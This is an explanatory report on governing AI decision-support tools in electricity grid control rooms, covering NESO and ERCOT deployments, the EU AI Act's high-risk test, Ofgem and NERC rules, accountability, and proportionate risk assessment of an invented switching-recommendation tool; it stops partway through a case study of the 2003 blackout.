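# Governing AI decision support in electricity grid operation: human oversight, proportionate risk assessment and communication

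## What AI does in a grid control room

A grid control room is where an electricity company, called the grid operator, monitors and controls its network day and night. A grid operator may run a transmission network (the high-voltage lines that carry bulk power across a country) or a distribution network (the lower-voltage lines that reach homes and businesses), or it may balance the whole system without owning any lines. Control-room operators are the people on shift who monitor the grid and have authority to act on it. For decades they have worked with software that calculates, warns and sometimes acts. Grid operators are now adding programs that learn from data, to forecast solar output, sort alarms or suggest which power station to turn down. Most of these programs provide decision support, meaning they inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes. An autonomous action is one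 that software carries out on the grid without prior human approval.

Two grid operators have published enough to show how far the use of AI in control rooms has gone. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the electricity system of Great Britain, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does the same for most of Texas. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT's review of how it uses AI and could use it, reports that ERCOT covers 90% of the state's load, with about 1,250 generating units and more than 27 million customers.

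### Balance, line limits and N-1 security

A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. The grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when demand falls short of it. The control centre that Ahmadi describes in *Volta programme* has to hold the frequency at 50 Hz for the whole of Great Britain.

Power lines also heat up and sag if they carry too much current. Power divides among the available paths according to physics, regardless of what the market has agreed. When a path would carry too much, the control room can change where the power comes from, or open and close switches to reroute it. Changing where the power comes from is expensive. *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing* (Woodhouse, 2026) explains how this works in Britain, where much of the wind power is in Scotland and the North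 Sea but most of the demand is in the south. NESO pays generators behind the bottleneck to stop and others in front of it to start, and these payments are the largest part of its balancing costs.

A grid that is within its limits now may still be insecure. Grid operators follow the N-1 security rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a large generator. For example, two identical parallel lines with a capacity of 100 MW each might be carrying 60 MW each, or 120 MW in total (illustrative figures). Both are within their limits, but if lightning disconnects one, the other has to carry all 120 MW and overloads. The safe limit for the pair is therefore 100 MW, not 200 MW, and the control-room operator has to act while every reading on the screen is still normal.

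Deadlines in this work run from fractions of a second to days. Protection equipment has to cut off a short circuit in roughly a tenth of a second, and batteries and generators have to begin correcting a fall in frequency within seconds. Both happen without human involvement. Over minutes, control-room operators tell power stations to raise or lower their output, switch lines and deal with alarms. Over hours, they decide which units should be running. NESO's energy team does this from a day ahead to four hours ahead. *Volta* (2025), NESO's summary of a project to help the team, describes the analysis as heavily manual, with 47 steps. Further ahead, planners decide when a line can come out of service for repair.

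### The tools already in place

The control room's work starts with telemetry, the measurements of voltage, power flow and switch position that substations send every few seconds. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects these measurements and carries commands back to the substations. Operators view and study the network through the energy management system, a suite of programs that sits above SCADA.

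Measurements contain errors and gaps, so one of those programs, the state estimator, computes the condition of the grid that best fits all the measurements. Let z_i be a measurement, σ_i its typical error, and h_i(x) the reading expected if the voltages across the grid were x. The program searches for the x that minimizes the sum of ((z_i − h_i(x)) / σ_i)². A measurement far from its fitted value is probably wrong.

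Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. It simulates the loss of one component at a time, recalculates the flows, and lists every overload or voltage problem that would follow. This routine calculation applies the N-1 rule and typically repeats every few minutes. Alarms cover problems that have already occurred, and a single storm can set off hundreds of them.

Some grid systems act without anyone's approval, and did so long before machine learning. Protection relays trip faulty lines, and low-frequency relays disconnect blocks of customers if the frequency drops too far. In Texas, the security-constrained economic dispatch program recalculates the cheapest safe output of the generators about every five minutes and sends them new targets. Engineers wrote the rules and equations behind all of these systems and can check them in advance, but bad data can still cause errors. ERCOT, the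 Texas grid operator, traced most of its market-price anomalies to erroneous inputs to the dispatch program, and some of these problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

Control rooms are also changing their ordinary software as they adopt AI tools. Under its investment plan for April 2026 to March 2028, NESO is replacing a network control system that it shares with the transmission owner National Grid, and is moving its balancing work from several old programs onto one Open Balancing Platform. New AI tools have to fit onto that platform, and the plan lists the platform not being ready for them as a risk to their timetable.

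### AI uses, from forecasting to autonomous action

The uses differ most in how much work people do between the AI's output and an action on the grid. The table lists them from the most human work to the least.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Weather forecasts, satellite images, past and live metering | Expected demand, wind or solar output, minutes to a week ahead | Control-room operators, who set schedules and reserves; market participants, where the grid operator publishes it |
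| Alarm sorting | The stream of alarms and the layout of the network | A shorter, ranked list, perhaps with a probable cause | The control-room operator, who investigates |
| Contingency screening | The estimated state of the grid and a list of possible failures | The failures that deserve full study | Engineers and control-room operators |
| Language-model assistants | A question in plain words, with manuals, procedures and sometimes live data | An answer, a summary or a suggested step | The person who asked |
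| Switching or dispatch recommendations | Grid state, limits, forecasts, costs and available actions | A specific action, such as opening a switch or turning down a unit | The control-room operator, who approves or rejects it |
| Autonomous action | The same | A command to equipment | Nobody beforehand; a person may supervise |

Most routine use falls in the first row. NESO's Platform for Energy Forecasting predicts wind and solar generation, national demand, and demand at the points where the transmission network feeds local networks. Its forecasts cover the same day, a day ahead and a week ahead. NESO feeds them into its control-room systems and publishes forecasts for the market. The best-known gain is in solar forecasting, where the British start-up Open Climate Fix combined weather forecasts, satellite images and live generation readings. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean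 energy transition* (2026) cites an independent review for the British government, which found that this halved NESO's solar forecasting errors and saves £30 million a year in reserve costs. The article gives neither the baseline nor the period of the comparison.

A second NESO tool predicts demand minute by minute. When NESO wrote its investment plan, the first release was already in the control room, engineers were still testing it, and full operation was due by March 2026. NESO calculated, rather than measured, a saving of about £43 million a year from this work. *Volta* (2025), NESO's summary of the research project behind the newer prediction models, assumes a 50 MW cut in real-time error and a price of £100 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the cut would save £43.8 million a year only if the tool delivered all of it in each of the year's 8,760 hours.

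By August 2025, ERCOT was using two forecasting tools of its own. One predicts the charge left in the batteries on its system, both individually and in total. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, usually cryptocurrency mines. Both update hourly and forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast is the average of seven machine-learning models. An additional neural network covers some extreme weather, presumably because past data include few such days.

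A forecast can cause harm even though it doesn't control any equipment. The grid operator buys reserve based on it, and if it is badly wrong, the operator can run short of power without staff ever having had a recommendation to reject. NESO is going a step further with a model called Dynamic Reserve Setting, which helps decide how much reserve to hold. NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy and Action Plan* (2026) includes the model's deployment among the milestones for the two years to March 2028.

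The evidence on alarm sorting is thinner and comes from a laboratory. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a dashboard from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies that applies an AI model to SCADA alarms and runs on site, with no outside cloud service. A related ERCOT program for the electricity market scans dispatch inputs and prices for anomalies so that the market validation team can find the cause sooner. ERCOT lists this program among techniques it has "already deployed" but then describes it as still in development, which is the safer reading.

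AI is attractive for contingency screening because it is fast. A full security study solves the network equations again for each possible failure, whereas a trained model can estimate the answers almost at once and leave the full calculation for the doubtful cases. ERCOT says that its existing studies are so slow that it has to limit their scope in real time, and that machine learning might allow a broader range, though it calls this assessment preliminary. A similar tool exists for outage planning, which takes place away from the control desk. When a network company asks to take a line out of service, the tool, which the AI company Faculty built for NESO, marks each possible slot as low, medium or high cost, and engineers then decide whether the outage can go ahead. Faculty's *Optimising decision-making in response to unexpected outages* claims that this sorting takes seconds instead of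 hours. This is the vendor's account of its own product, and the millions of pounds it mentions are potential savings.

Grid operators have so far used language models for office work. NESO has an internal assistant, NESO.GPT, and a tool for questions about the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for companies connected to the system. ERCOT envisions models that read live grid data, spot problems and recommend emergency measures, including load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. It describes parts of this in the present tense, as if such assistants were already in use, but the passage is in a chapter on potential uses. In the same review, ERCOT warns that language models lack safety guardrails and training in the physics of power systems, and that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

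NESO's Volta programme, which began in 2021 with the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, aims to bring AI into the control room. Its Advanced Scheduling Adviser is meant to shorten the 47-step process by recommending which units to schedule. A £1 million project to design the adviser and build a proof of concept was scheduled to run from May 2025 to February 2026. The investment plan schedules first delivery onto the balancing platform for between April and June 2027. The plan rates the impact of the adviser not being delivered at 5, the highest score it gives any risk on that platform, and NESO's response is to have a conventional rule-based scheduler ready to use instead.

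The larger Volta project is the Grand Optimiser, which aims to coordinate the separate calculations for energy, reserve and other services. NESO's partner is Tapestry, a venture inside Alphabet's research arm X. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes the work as design, consisting of an architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface. First deployment is due between January and March 2028. The system diagram that Woodhouse reproduces includes both decision support for control-room operators and control signals, but does not show whether a person would approve each signal.

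In standard terminology, a system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. In the plan for its new control-room workspace, NESO commits to keeping "the human in the loop for assurance". Its June 2026 strategy also lists a "safe path to automation" among the outcomes it wants by 2031, so the commitment describes the present design and may not apply to later ones. None of the AI deployments that NESO and ERCOT describe in these documents lets a learned model switch lines or dispatch power stations on its own.

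### A tool that recommends switching

Switching recommendations are the ones that bear most directly on the equipment. Opening or closing a switch at a substation changes the paths open to the current, and the right change can relieve an overloaded line without a payment to any generator. Engineers call the search for such changes network topology optimisation. At NESO this search is entirely manual and depends on experience. It is difficult because there are so many combinations. With 1,000 possible switching actions (an illustrative figure), there are about 166 million ways to choose three.

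NESO commissioned a study of whether software could do the searching. The project team interviewed six vendors and nine transmission operators in Europe, the United States, Asia and Australia. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* (2025) reports that neither the interviews nor the published material revealed a decision-support tool in use that handles thermal overloads, voltage and dynamic stability (whether generators stay in step after a disturbance) together. Vendors have mostly solved the thermal part. NESO has since asked innovators for help with the stability part, because existing stability algorithms are too complex to run inside an optimiser.

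The study estimates that combining two or three switching actions could save NESO a further 1–3% of its £2.5 billion balancing bill, or up to about £75 million a year. This estimate is based on interviews and literature rather than a trial. NESO expects the whole programme to take ten years and plans to start building the first modules between January and March 2028. One obstacle is the control-room operator's attention. *EIP161* (Blackwell and Dytham, 2026), a NESO request for better displays, warns that such tools will stream far more options to each operator, when existing data are already hard to interpret and scattered across different systems.

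Now suppose that a grid operator has such a tool anyway. The company, the tool and all its numbers are invented for illustration. Every few minutes the software checks the latest state estimate for lines that are overloaded, or would be if one component failed. It searches the available switches for a remedy, checks each candidate against thermal limits, and displays the best one with the flows it predicts. The control-room operator studies the recommendation and approves or rejects it. No switch moves until the operator approves, so there is a human in the loop.

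The tool makes 20 recommendations a day in each control room, or one every 72 minutes on average. The grid operator is piloting it in one room and intends to install it in all 12. The pilot produces 7,300 recommendations a year, and the tool would produce 87,600 across all 12 rooms.

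## Finding the rules that apply and who is accountable

Before the fictional grid operator starts its pilot, it has to find out which rules apply to the switching tool and who will be accountable for its recommendations. Both depend on where the grid is. The European Union's AI law has a category for electricity supply. Great Britain has no equivalent law, and its energy regulator relies on existing licences, supplemented by guidance. In North America, mandatory reliability standards govern the control room, but they apply to AI only through the people, data and computers involved.

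### The EU AI Act's test for electricity supply

The AI Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and requires almost nothing of most other software. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* reports that the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. A grid operator's duties under the Act therefore depend almost entirely on whether a tool is high-risk.

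The Act applies to the tool only if it is an AI system. Article 3(1) defines these as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a conventional contingency-analysis program probably falls outside the Act. We assume that the switching tool has learned from past grid data which switches to try first, so it is an AI system.

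Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in running essential infrastructure, including electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Recommending switching is plainly part of operating an electricity supply. But the Commission's draft guidelines on classification add a condition. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, explains that a member state must have designated the company using the system as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience. The same tool would therefore be high-risk at a designated transmission company but not at a small distribution company without the designation. A grid operator need not tell its supplier that it has been designated and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in the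 tender.

The hard part is deciding what counts as a "safety component". Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this definition in July 2026. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name) determines that purpose. A new Article 6(1a) also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation.

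Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this a narrower test. That is true of the first way of qualifying, but the second still applies, and the European Union reinforced it with Article 6(1b). Under that article, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component despite the exclusion, so a supplier can't take a dangerous tool out of the category by selling it as an optimiser. Article 6(1b) doesn't mention property, however, so it is unclear whether an optimiser qualifies if its failure could only damage equipment such as a transformer.

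Recital 55 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Software that a grid cannot run without might therefore not be a safety component, even though an add-on monitor can be. The switching tool easily meets the condition that the grid can function without it, because control-room operators can look for switching actions by hand, as NESO's do now. It is much less clear whether the tool protects the grid "directly".

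### What the Commission's draft examples settle

The European Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026. On their web page, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission warns that the examples are not exhaustive and may change. The table below condenses the electricity examples from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

| System | High-risk in the draft? | Commission's reasoning |
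|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control that guard a site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection in grid data, to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions |
| Anomaly detection in grid data, for a person to check or for later improvements | No | It only enriches the person's decision |
| Warnings of coming outages, sent to the control centre | No | One precaution among several; it does not act by itself |
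| Demand forecasts for optimising the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance, supervised by a person | No | No direct link between the system and potential harm |
| An assistant that predicts consumption and makes recommendations | No | No direct safety function |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | It serves cybersecurity only and runs apart from grid control |
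| Checks on photographs of newly installed meters | No | No direct safety function |

The second and third rows describe almost the same software. They seem to differ in how close the decision is to a critical function, but the draft doesn't define the cutoff.

The European Commission's reasoning on outage warnings is also weak. It correctly points out that a false warning creates no outage, but a missed warning is more dangerous, because staff who have come to rely on the system may assume that no warning means no problem. On imbalance forecasts, the Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead dispatch decisions, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, yet it excludes the system because the link to harm is not direct. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes components whose failure endangers people.

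Keeping a human in the loop does not take the switching tool out of the high-risk category. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on classification. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk (Article 14). The examples do not follow this principle consistently, since several of the exclusions rely on a person who checks the output.

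None of the examples is a tool that recommends switching. The closest excluded example is the outage warning, after which the control-room operator may decide to switch loads. The closest included example is anomaly detection that supports decisions about load distribution and grid stability. The switching tool goes further than either because it specifies which switch to operate. A wrong recommendation, once approved, changes the paths that current can take through the grid, which a false warning does not.

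The supplier could reasonably argue that the tool is not high-risk, because the control-room operator can reject every recommendation, the ordinary contingency analysis still runs, and protection relays still cut off faults. If the tool were sold only as a way to avoid paying generators, its purpose would look like optimisation. But the tool in this example exists to relieve insecure lines, and preventing overloads protects both equipment and the people near it. It is safer to plan on the tool being high-risk, since the grid operator would only have done some unnecessary paperwork if that proved wrong, whereas wrongly assuming the opposite could mean reconstructing test records and design documents for a tool already in use.

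The draft guidelines may also change. They date from 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus amended the definition they interpret. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Florence School of Regulation expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026. A grid operator should check for the final text before relying on any example in the draft. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, though judges may take them into account.

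### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act names four situations in which this exception can apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

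McCann FitzGerald expects these exceptions to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a grid does more than a narrow supporting task. That seems right for the switching tool. It gives the control-room operator a complete proposal to approve or reject, with the switch named and the resulting flows worked out, although its supplier could still describe this as preparatory work. The tool would have a better claim to an exception if the operator planned the switching first and the software then checked the plan, because it would be improving finished human work. A provider that relies on an exception must document its assessment before the system goes into service.

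### Dates and duties

The Omnibus moved the start date of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new date is fixed and does not depend on the publication of technical standards, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that entered the market or went into service before that date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the grid operator completes its pilot early and puts the tool into regular service in one control room in, say, September 2027, that version would stay outside the high-risk duties. According to Legal 500, the test applies to each type and model, which suggests that the other 11 rooms could later install the same version on the same terms. But software that learns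 from data seldom stays the same for long, and the amended article does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a state-owned grid operator needs legal advice on whether it counts as a public authority.

The heaviest duties fall on the provider. It has to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, and control the quality of the training data;
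- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- supply instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it;
- meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system and assess the product's conformity before release.

For electricity systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside certification body. The deployer, meaning the company that uses the system, has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs, keep its logs for at least six months, report serious incidents and inform workers. Separate rules govern testing in real-world conditions before release.

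Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to attend to their staff's AI literacy, whether or not a system is high-risk. The Omnibus softened this into a duty to take measures that support literacy, and they do not have to guarantee any individual's level.

Under Article 25, a grid operator that buys its software still becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an operator that buys a cost optimiser and starts using it to relieve insecure lines takes on the provider's duties, and it needs the original supplier's help to fulfil them. The European Union now says that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that its product was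 not to be turned into a high-risk system. The operator's lawyers should check the licence agreement for such a clause before the purchase, because it could leave the operator with a provider's duties but without the documents to meet them.

### How broad should "safety component" be?

People dispute the definition because of those duties. All of them apply to a system inside the category and almost none to a system just outside it, with no middle tier for tools that carry moderate risk.

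In its response to a Commission consultation, Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, asked for the category to be limited to AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, leaving out supportive and peripheral algorithms. It argued that a broad definition would add compliance work without improving safety. It also warned that documentation and logging could destroy the business case for some tools, delay the development of others, and force companies to shut down useful algorithms for lack of resources. Such shutdowns are also a safety concern, because a control room that loses an accurate forecast has to work with a worse one.

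These predictions come from companies that would bear the costs, so they deserve some caution. Eurelectric also asked whether a company that uses a high-risk system internally becomes both provider and deployer, and must therefore carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act already covers most of this. A grid operator that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer, while one that buys a tool and uses it as intended is only a deployer. Article 27, which requires the rights assessment, exempts the critical infrastructure category, so grid tools do not need one.

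The case for a broad definition is that AI can harm customers indirectly. The Florence School of Regulation reports that stakeholders and researchers have often called the definition too narrow because it could leave out uses such as demand-side management, in which software shifts customers' consumption to suit the grid. Software that shifted the consumption of 200,000 heat pumps at once (an illustrative number) could disturb the grid's balance as much as losing a large power station, even though it has no "direct safety function". Forecasts raise the same problem because a bad one can leave the grid short of reserve.

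Eurelectric has the better argument on ordinary forecasting. A grid operator checks forecasts against actual outcomes every day, holds reserve against errors, and has other systems to deal with a shortfall. The case for breadth is stronger where the software proposes a specific action on the grid, or where one program controls many devices at once, because there is less time to notice an error and the error itself changes the grid. On this view, the draft draws the line in the wrong place by emphasizing direct protection, because how quickly an error would cause harm and what else would catch it matter more than whether the supplier intended the software for safety.

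### Great Britain: guidance beside binding licences

Ofgem regulates Great Britain's energy markets and networks. In May 2026 it published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)*, guidance that sets out good practice for companies to consider. The guidance creates no licence conditions, and legislation, licences and industry codes prevail where they conflict with it. Ofgem considers the existing framework adequate for AI for now, but may change its approach as the technology develops.

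Departing from the guidance is therefore not a breach in itself, but Ofgem states that the use of AI neither excuses nor mitigates a licence breach. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover and order redress for consumers. It may also consider a company's adherence to recognised AI standards when it assesses compliance, so voluntary standards can have some practical effect.

The licence conditions that Ofgem gives as examples concern fair treatment of customers and the operational capability of energy suppliers, which have little to do with switching. For a transmission company, the more relevant obligation is the licence requirement to follow the national Security and Quality of Supply Standard, which contains Britain's version of the N-1 rule. A switching action that leaves the network insecure can put the company in breach of that standard, whether an engineer or software suggested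 it. The practical first step in Britain is to list the licence and code obligations that each recommendation could affect. The company can then use the guidance to show how it manages the risk of breaching them.

Ofgem says board members should be accountable, have ultimate oversight and be responsible for how duties are delegated. They need enough competence to question what they are told, and regular information on the AI's performance, its risks and what has been learned from operating it. Managers below the board should assign clear roles down the chain, including to suppliers, and give decision-makers the authority to act on risks and a route for escalating them. Each project should have an agreed justification for using AI, along with change control, testing, regular review, internal audit and records that include meeting minutes.

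For the switching tool, this might mean that the board decides whether, and on what conditions, the company will use AI recommendations in live switching. The head of operations would own the risk, and the project manager would control which version is running and keep the test results. The company does not need a new committee for this, since Ofgem accepts arrangements that are not specific to AI, provided they allow for AI's characteristics.

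The weakness of the approach is that it settles few hard cases. The guidance says that a board may need to agree the AI strategy "in some circumstances" and that testing should be "proportionate", but it doesn't specify how many tests would satisfy the regulator. Ofgem argues that detailed rules would have to anticipate every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes this fast. That is reasonable, but it means companies have to set their own thresholds and defend them afterwards.

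### North America: reliability standards that reach AI indirectly

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces mandatory standards for the bulk power system, which is the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves these standards. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, reports more than 1,800 registered companies and over 100 standards. The standards do not cover local distribution, so a company that runs only low-voltage lines has to look to its state or provincial regulator for its rules.

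Several of these standards would apply to the switching tool even though they don't mention AI. The personnel standard PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. A company could not fill such a position with the tool, which can't hold a certificate, or with an uncertified employee who follows its suggestions.

The operating standard TOP-001 gives a transmission operator its authority to act. The operator must maintain the reliability of its area through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions, which other companies must generally obey. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel and specifically excludes discussion of possible options. An AI tool's recommendation is therefore only an option until a certified person issues it as a command.

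TOP-001 also requires an assessment of the grid's present and potential condition at least every 30 minutes. A companion standard, TOP-010, requires procedures for checking the quality of the data and analysis behind that assessment, and a separate monitor that warns staff if the alarm system fails. These duties hardly apply to the switching tool if it only adds suggestions, but if the grid operator starts using the tool's calculations in the required assessment, the operator needs a way to judge their quality and tell its staff when they are unreliable.

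NERC's cyber security standards probably require the most work. They cover, among other equipment, computers whose failure or misuse could harm the bulk power system within 15 minutes. A tool that misleads a control-room operator about a live switching action could meet that test. The grid operator would then have to restrict access to the tool, control changes to its software and consider risks from its supplier. These controls would be hard to apply to a cloud-based model that the supplier updates at will.

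NERC proposed no AI-specific standard in its 2024 submission. It was still assessing the uses of AI, and described work with industry on guidance for deploying new technologies. This position is more than two years old, so a grid operator should check NERC's current list of standards projects. The submission is also a poor guide to risk because its stated focus is the benefits of AI. NERC discloses that its list of possible uses draws on public material, including a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated information.

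NERC suggests that AI tools would let less experienced control-room operators perform the tasks of senior ones. That could ease a shortage of skilled staff, but the person with authority to reject a recommendation would then be less able to tell when it is wrong.

### Who answers when a recommendation is wrong

In an illustrative failure at the invented company, a substation wrongly reports a switch as open. The tool relies on that report and recommends a change that appears to relieve an overloaded line. The control-room operator approves the change. The line overloads further, protection disconnects it, a transformer is damaged and 40,000 customers lose power.

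The grid operator answers to the regulator, even when it buys the software from someone else. Ofgem considers it well established that an organisation cannot outsource responsibility or accountability for safety. NERC's standards likewise bind the registered company. In the EU, the grid operator would also answer for a deployer's duties if the tool is high-risk, and for a provider's duties if it built the tool or changed its purpose.

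The supplier's liability is harder to establish. The AI Act sets duties to be met in advance but has no rules on compensation. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. The EU has instead extended its product liability rules to software, so that a person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving fault. These rules do not cover damage to the transformer. The Florence School of Regulation illustrates this limit with a nearly identical case, in which a malfunctioning AI system damages the network it was meant to improve. The grid operator would have to rely on its contract and on national law, which differs between member states.

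The contract therefore has to cover cases where responsibility is disputed. Here, the supplier could fairly argue that the false reading came from the grid operator's own substation, and the grid operator could respond that telemetry errors are common and a competent supplier would have designed for them. Ofgem recommends that contracts allocate the risks and make legal liability clear, and that users have access to information about an AI system's failure modes. The parties will also need a record of the inputs, the software version, the recommendation and the approval to show where the error began.

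The control-room operator had the authority to reject the recommendation and did not, and that authority carries some professional responsibility. If the operator ignored a visible warning, the employer can reasonably treat that as it would any other operating error. But here the screen showed flows calculated from the same false reading, so a careful check of the display would have made the recommendation look correct. The company also cannot use the average gap of 72 minutes between recommendations to show that operators had time to check them, because a storm could bring several within minutes. If an operator had no independent information or no time to use it, the fault lies mainly with the managers who decided that approval was a sufficient safeguard.

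The invented company should put in writing who is accountable for what before the pilot begins. The control-room operator decides whether to follow each recommendation and may reject any of them without giving a reason. The head of operations is accountable for making sure the operator has a real choice, which means providing a second source for switch positions, enough staff during storms, and an instruction to ignore the tool when its data are in doubt.

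## Assessing risk in proportion to the use

The head of operations at the invented company must decide how thoroughly to examine the switching tool before the pilot. A brief review could miss a hazard, but an exhaustive one would keep engineers from assessing tools that may be more dangerous. Proportionality means matching the effort of assessment and control to the likelihood and severity of harm. Ofgem expects companies to consider harm to consumers, the energy system and market integrity, so a company can't assess only its own losses.

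### Six steps

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: mapping the context, measuring the risks, managing them, and governing the whole process. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept. Ofgem lists the framework among those it keeps under review, but its link leads to a 2022 draft, so companies should look up the final version. Ofgem's own guidance adds nine risk practices that are closer to engineering. Together, the framework and the guidance support a six-step procedure.

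The assessor begins by writing down the decision the tool influences. "Supports grid operation" is too vague to assess. For the switching tool, the decision is whether to open or close a named switch on the live network. This decision is made about 20 times a day, using the latest state estimate. Ofgem advises companies to treat the AI as one component of a larger system, so the description also covers the telemetry, the display, the control-room operator and the protection relays.

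The second step is to compare the AI with a conventional method. Engineers could keep searching for switching actions by hand, or ordinary software could search a fixed list of plans that engineers have already studied. If, for example, 50 such plans would deliver most of the saving, the company may not need AI. The comparison also has to account for human mistakes, because tired people miss good options and make switching errors.

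Third, the assessor lists the failure modes, meaning the ways the tool and the people using it could go wrong. The table gives examples for the switching tool.

| Failure mode | Example | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A substation reports a closed switch as open | A second source for switch positions |
| Missing check | The action relieves an overload but pushes voltage too low | A conventional voltage and stability study before approval |
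| Unfamiliar conditions | Two lines are out for repair in a combination absent from the training data | No recommendations outside the tested range |
| Old output | The grid changes while the recommendation is on the screen | An expiry time, and a fresh calculation at approval |
| Silence | The tool stalls, and staff assume that no action is needed | A monitor that raises an alarm |
| Loss of skill | Staff rarely search by hand any more | Regular shifts without the tool |
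| Software change | A supplier's update alters the ranking of actions | Tests of each version, and a way back to the last one |

Ofgem also warns about overreporting positive outcomes. For example, a project team might count every approved recommendation as a success, even if the control-room operator would have found the same action unaided. Opaque models add a further difficulty because a malfunction can look exactly like normal operation. The assessor should therefore ask how anyone would notice each failure mode.

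The fourth step is to estimate likelihood and consequence for the whole system. The assessor follows an error from the recommendation through the approval to the changed power flows, and asks which lines would then disconnect and where their power would go. People and protection equipment can stop an error or make it worse. Ofgem considers an AI component's reliability so hard to determine that the surrounding system will probably have to provide much of the overall reliability. The consequences go beyond lost supply, since reconnecting a line while a crew is working on it could kill someone.

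The most dependable controls don't rely on anyone's attention. The company could remove from the tool's list every switch that might energise a line under repair. Where it can't remove a hazard, it can restrict the tool's authority, detect errors sooner or prepare a fallback (a tested way of operating without the tool). Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026), a consultancy's submission, points out that controls also reduce a tool's benefits. A ten-minute study before each approval might make the switching tool useless in a fast-moving emergency, and the company would then be better off using it only in calm conditions.

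Finally, the company records the decision, the alternatives it rejected, the failure modes, the evidence for each estimate, the controls and their owners, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk. It should also record what would lead it to reopen the assessment. Frontier Economics suggests triggers such as a major model update, a change in what the tool is allowed to do, or a failure at another company with the same supplier. For a minor tool, the whole record can fit on a page.

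### The silent alarms of August 2003

Silent failure is the easiest failure mode to leave out of a risk assessment, because nothing visible happens. It contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) put the lost load at 61,800 MW, and some parts of the United States waited two days for power. The programs that failed were conventional software rather than AI, but they were used for decision support, and the people who relied on them did not know that they had stopped working.

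The blackout originated in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official investigation, found that the system could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible failures just before 15:05, about an hour before the uncontrolled collapse began.

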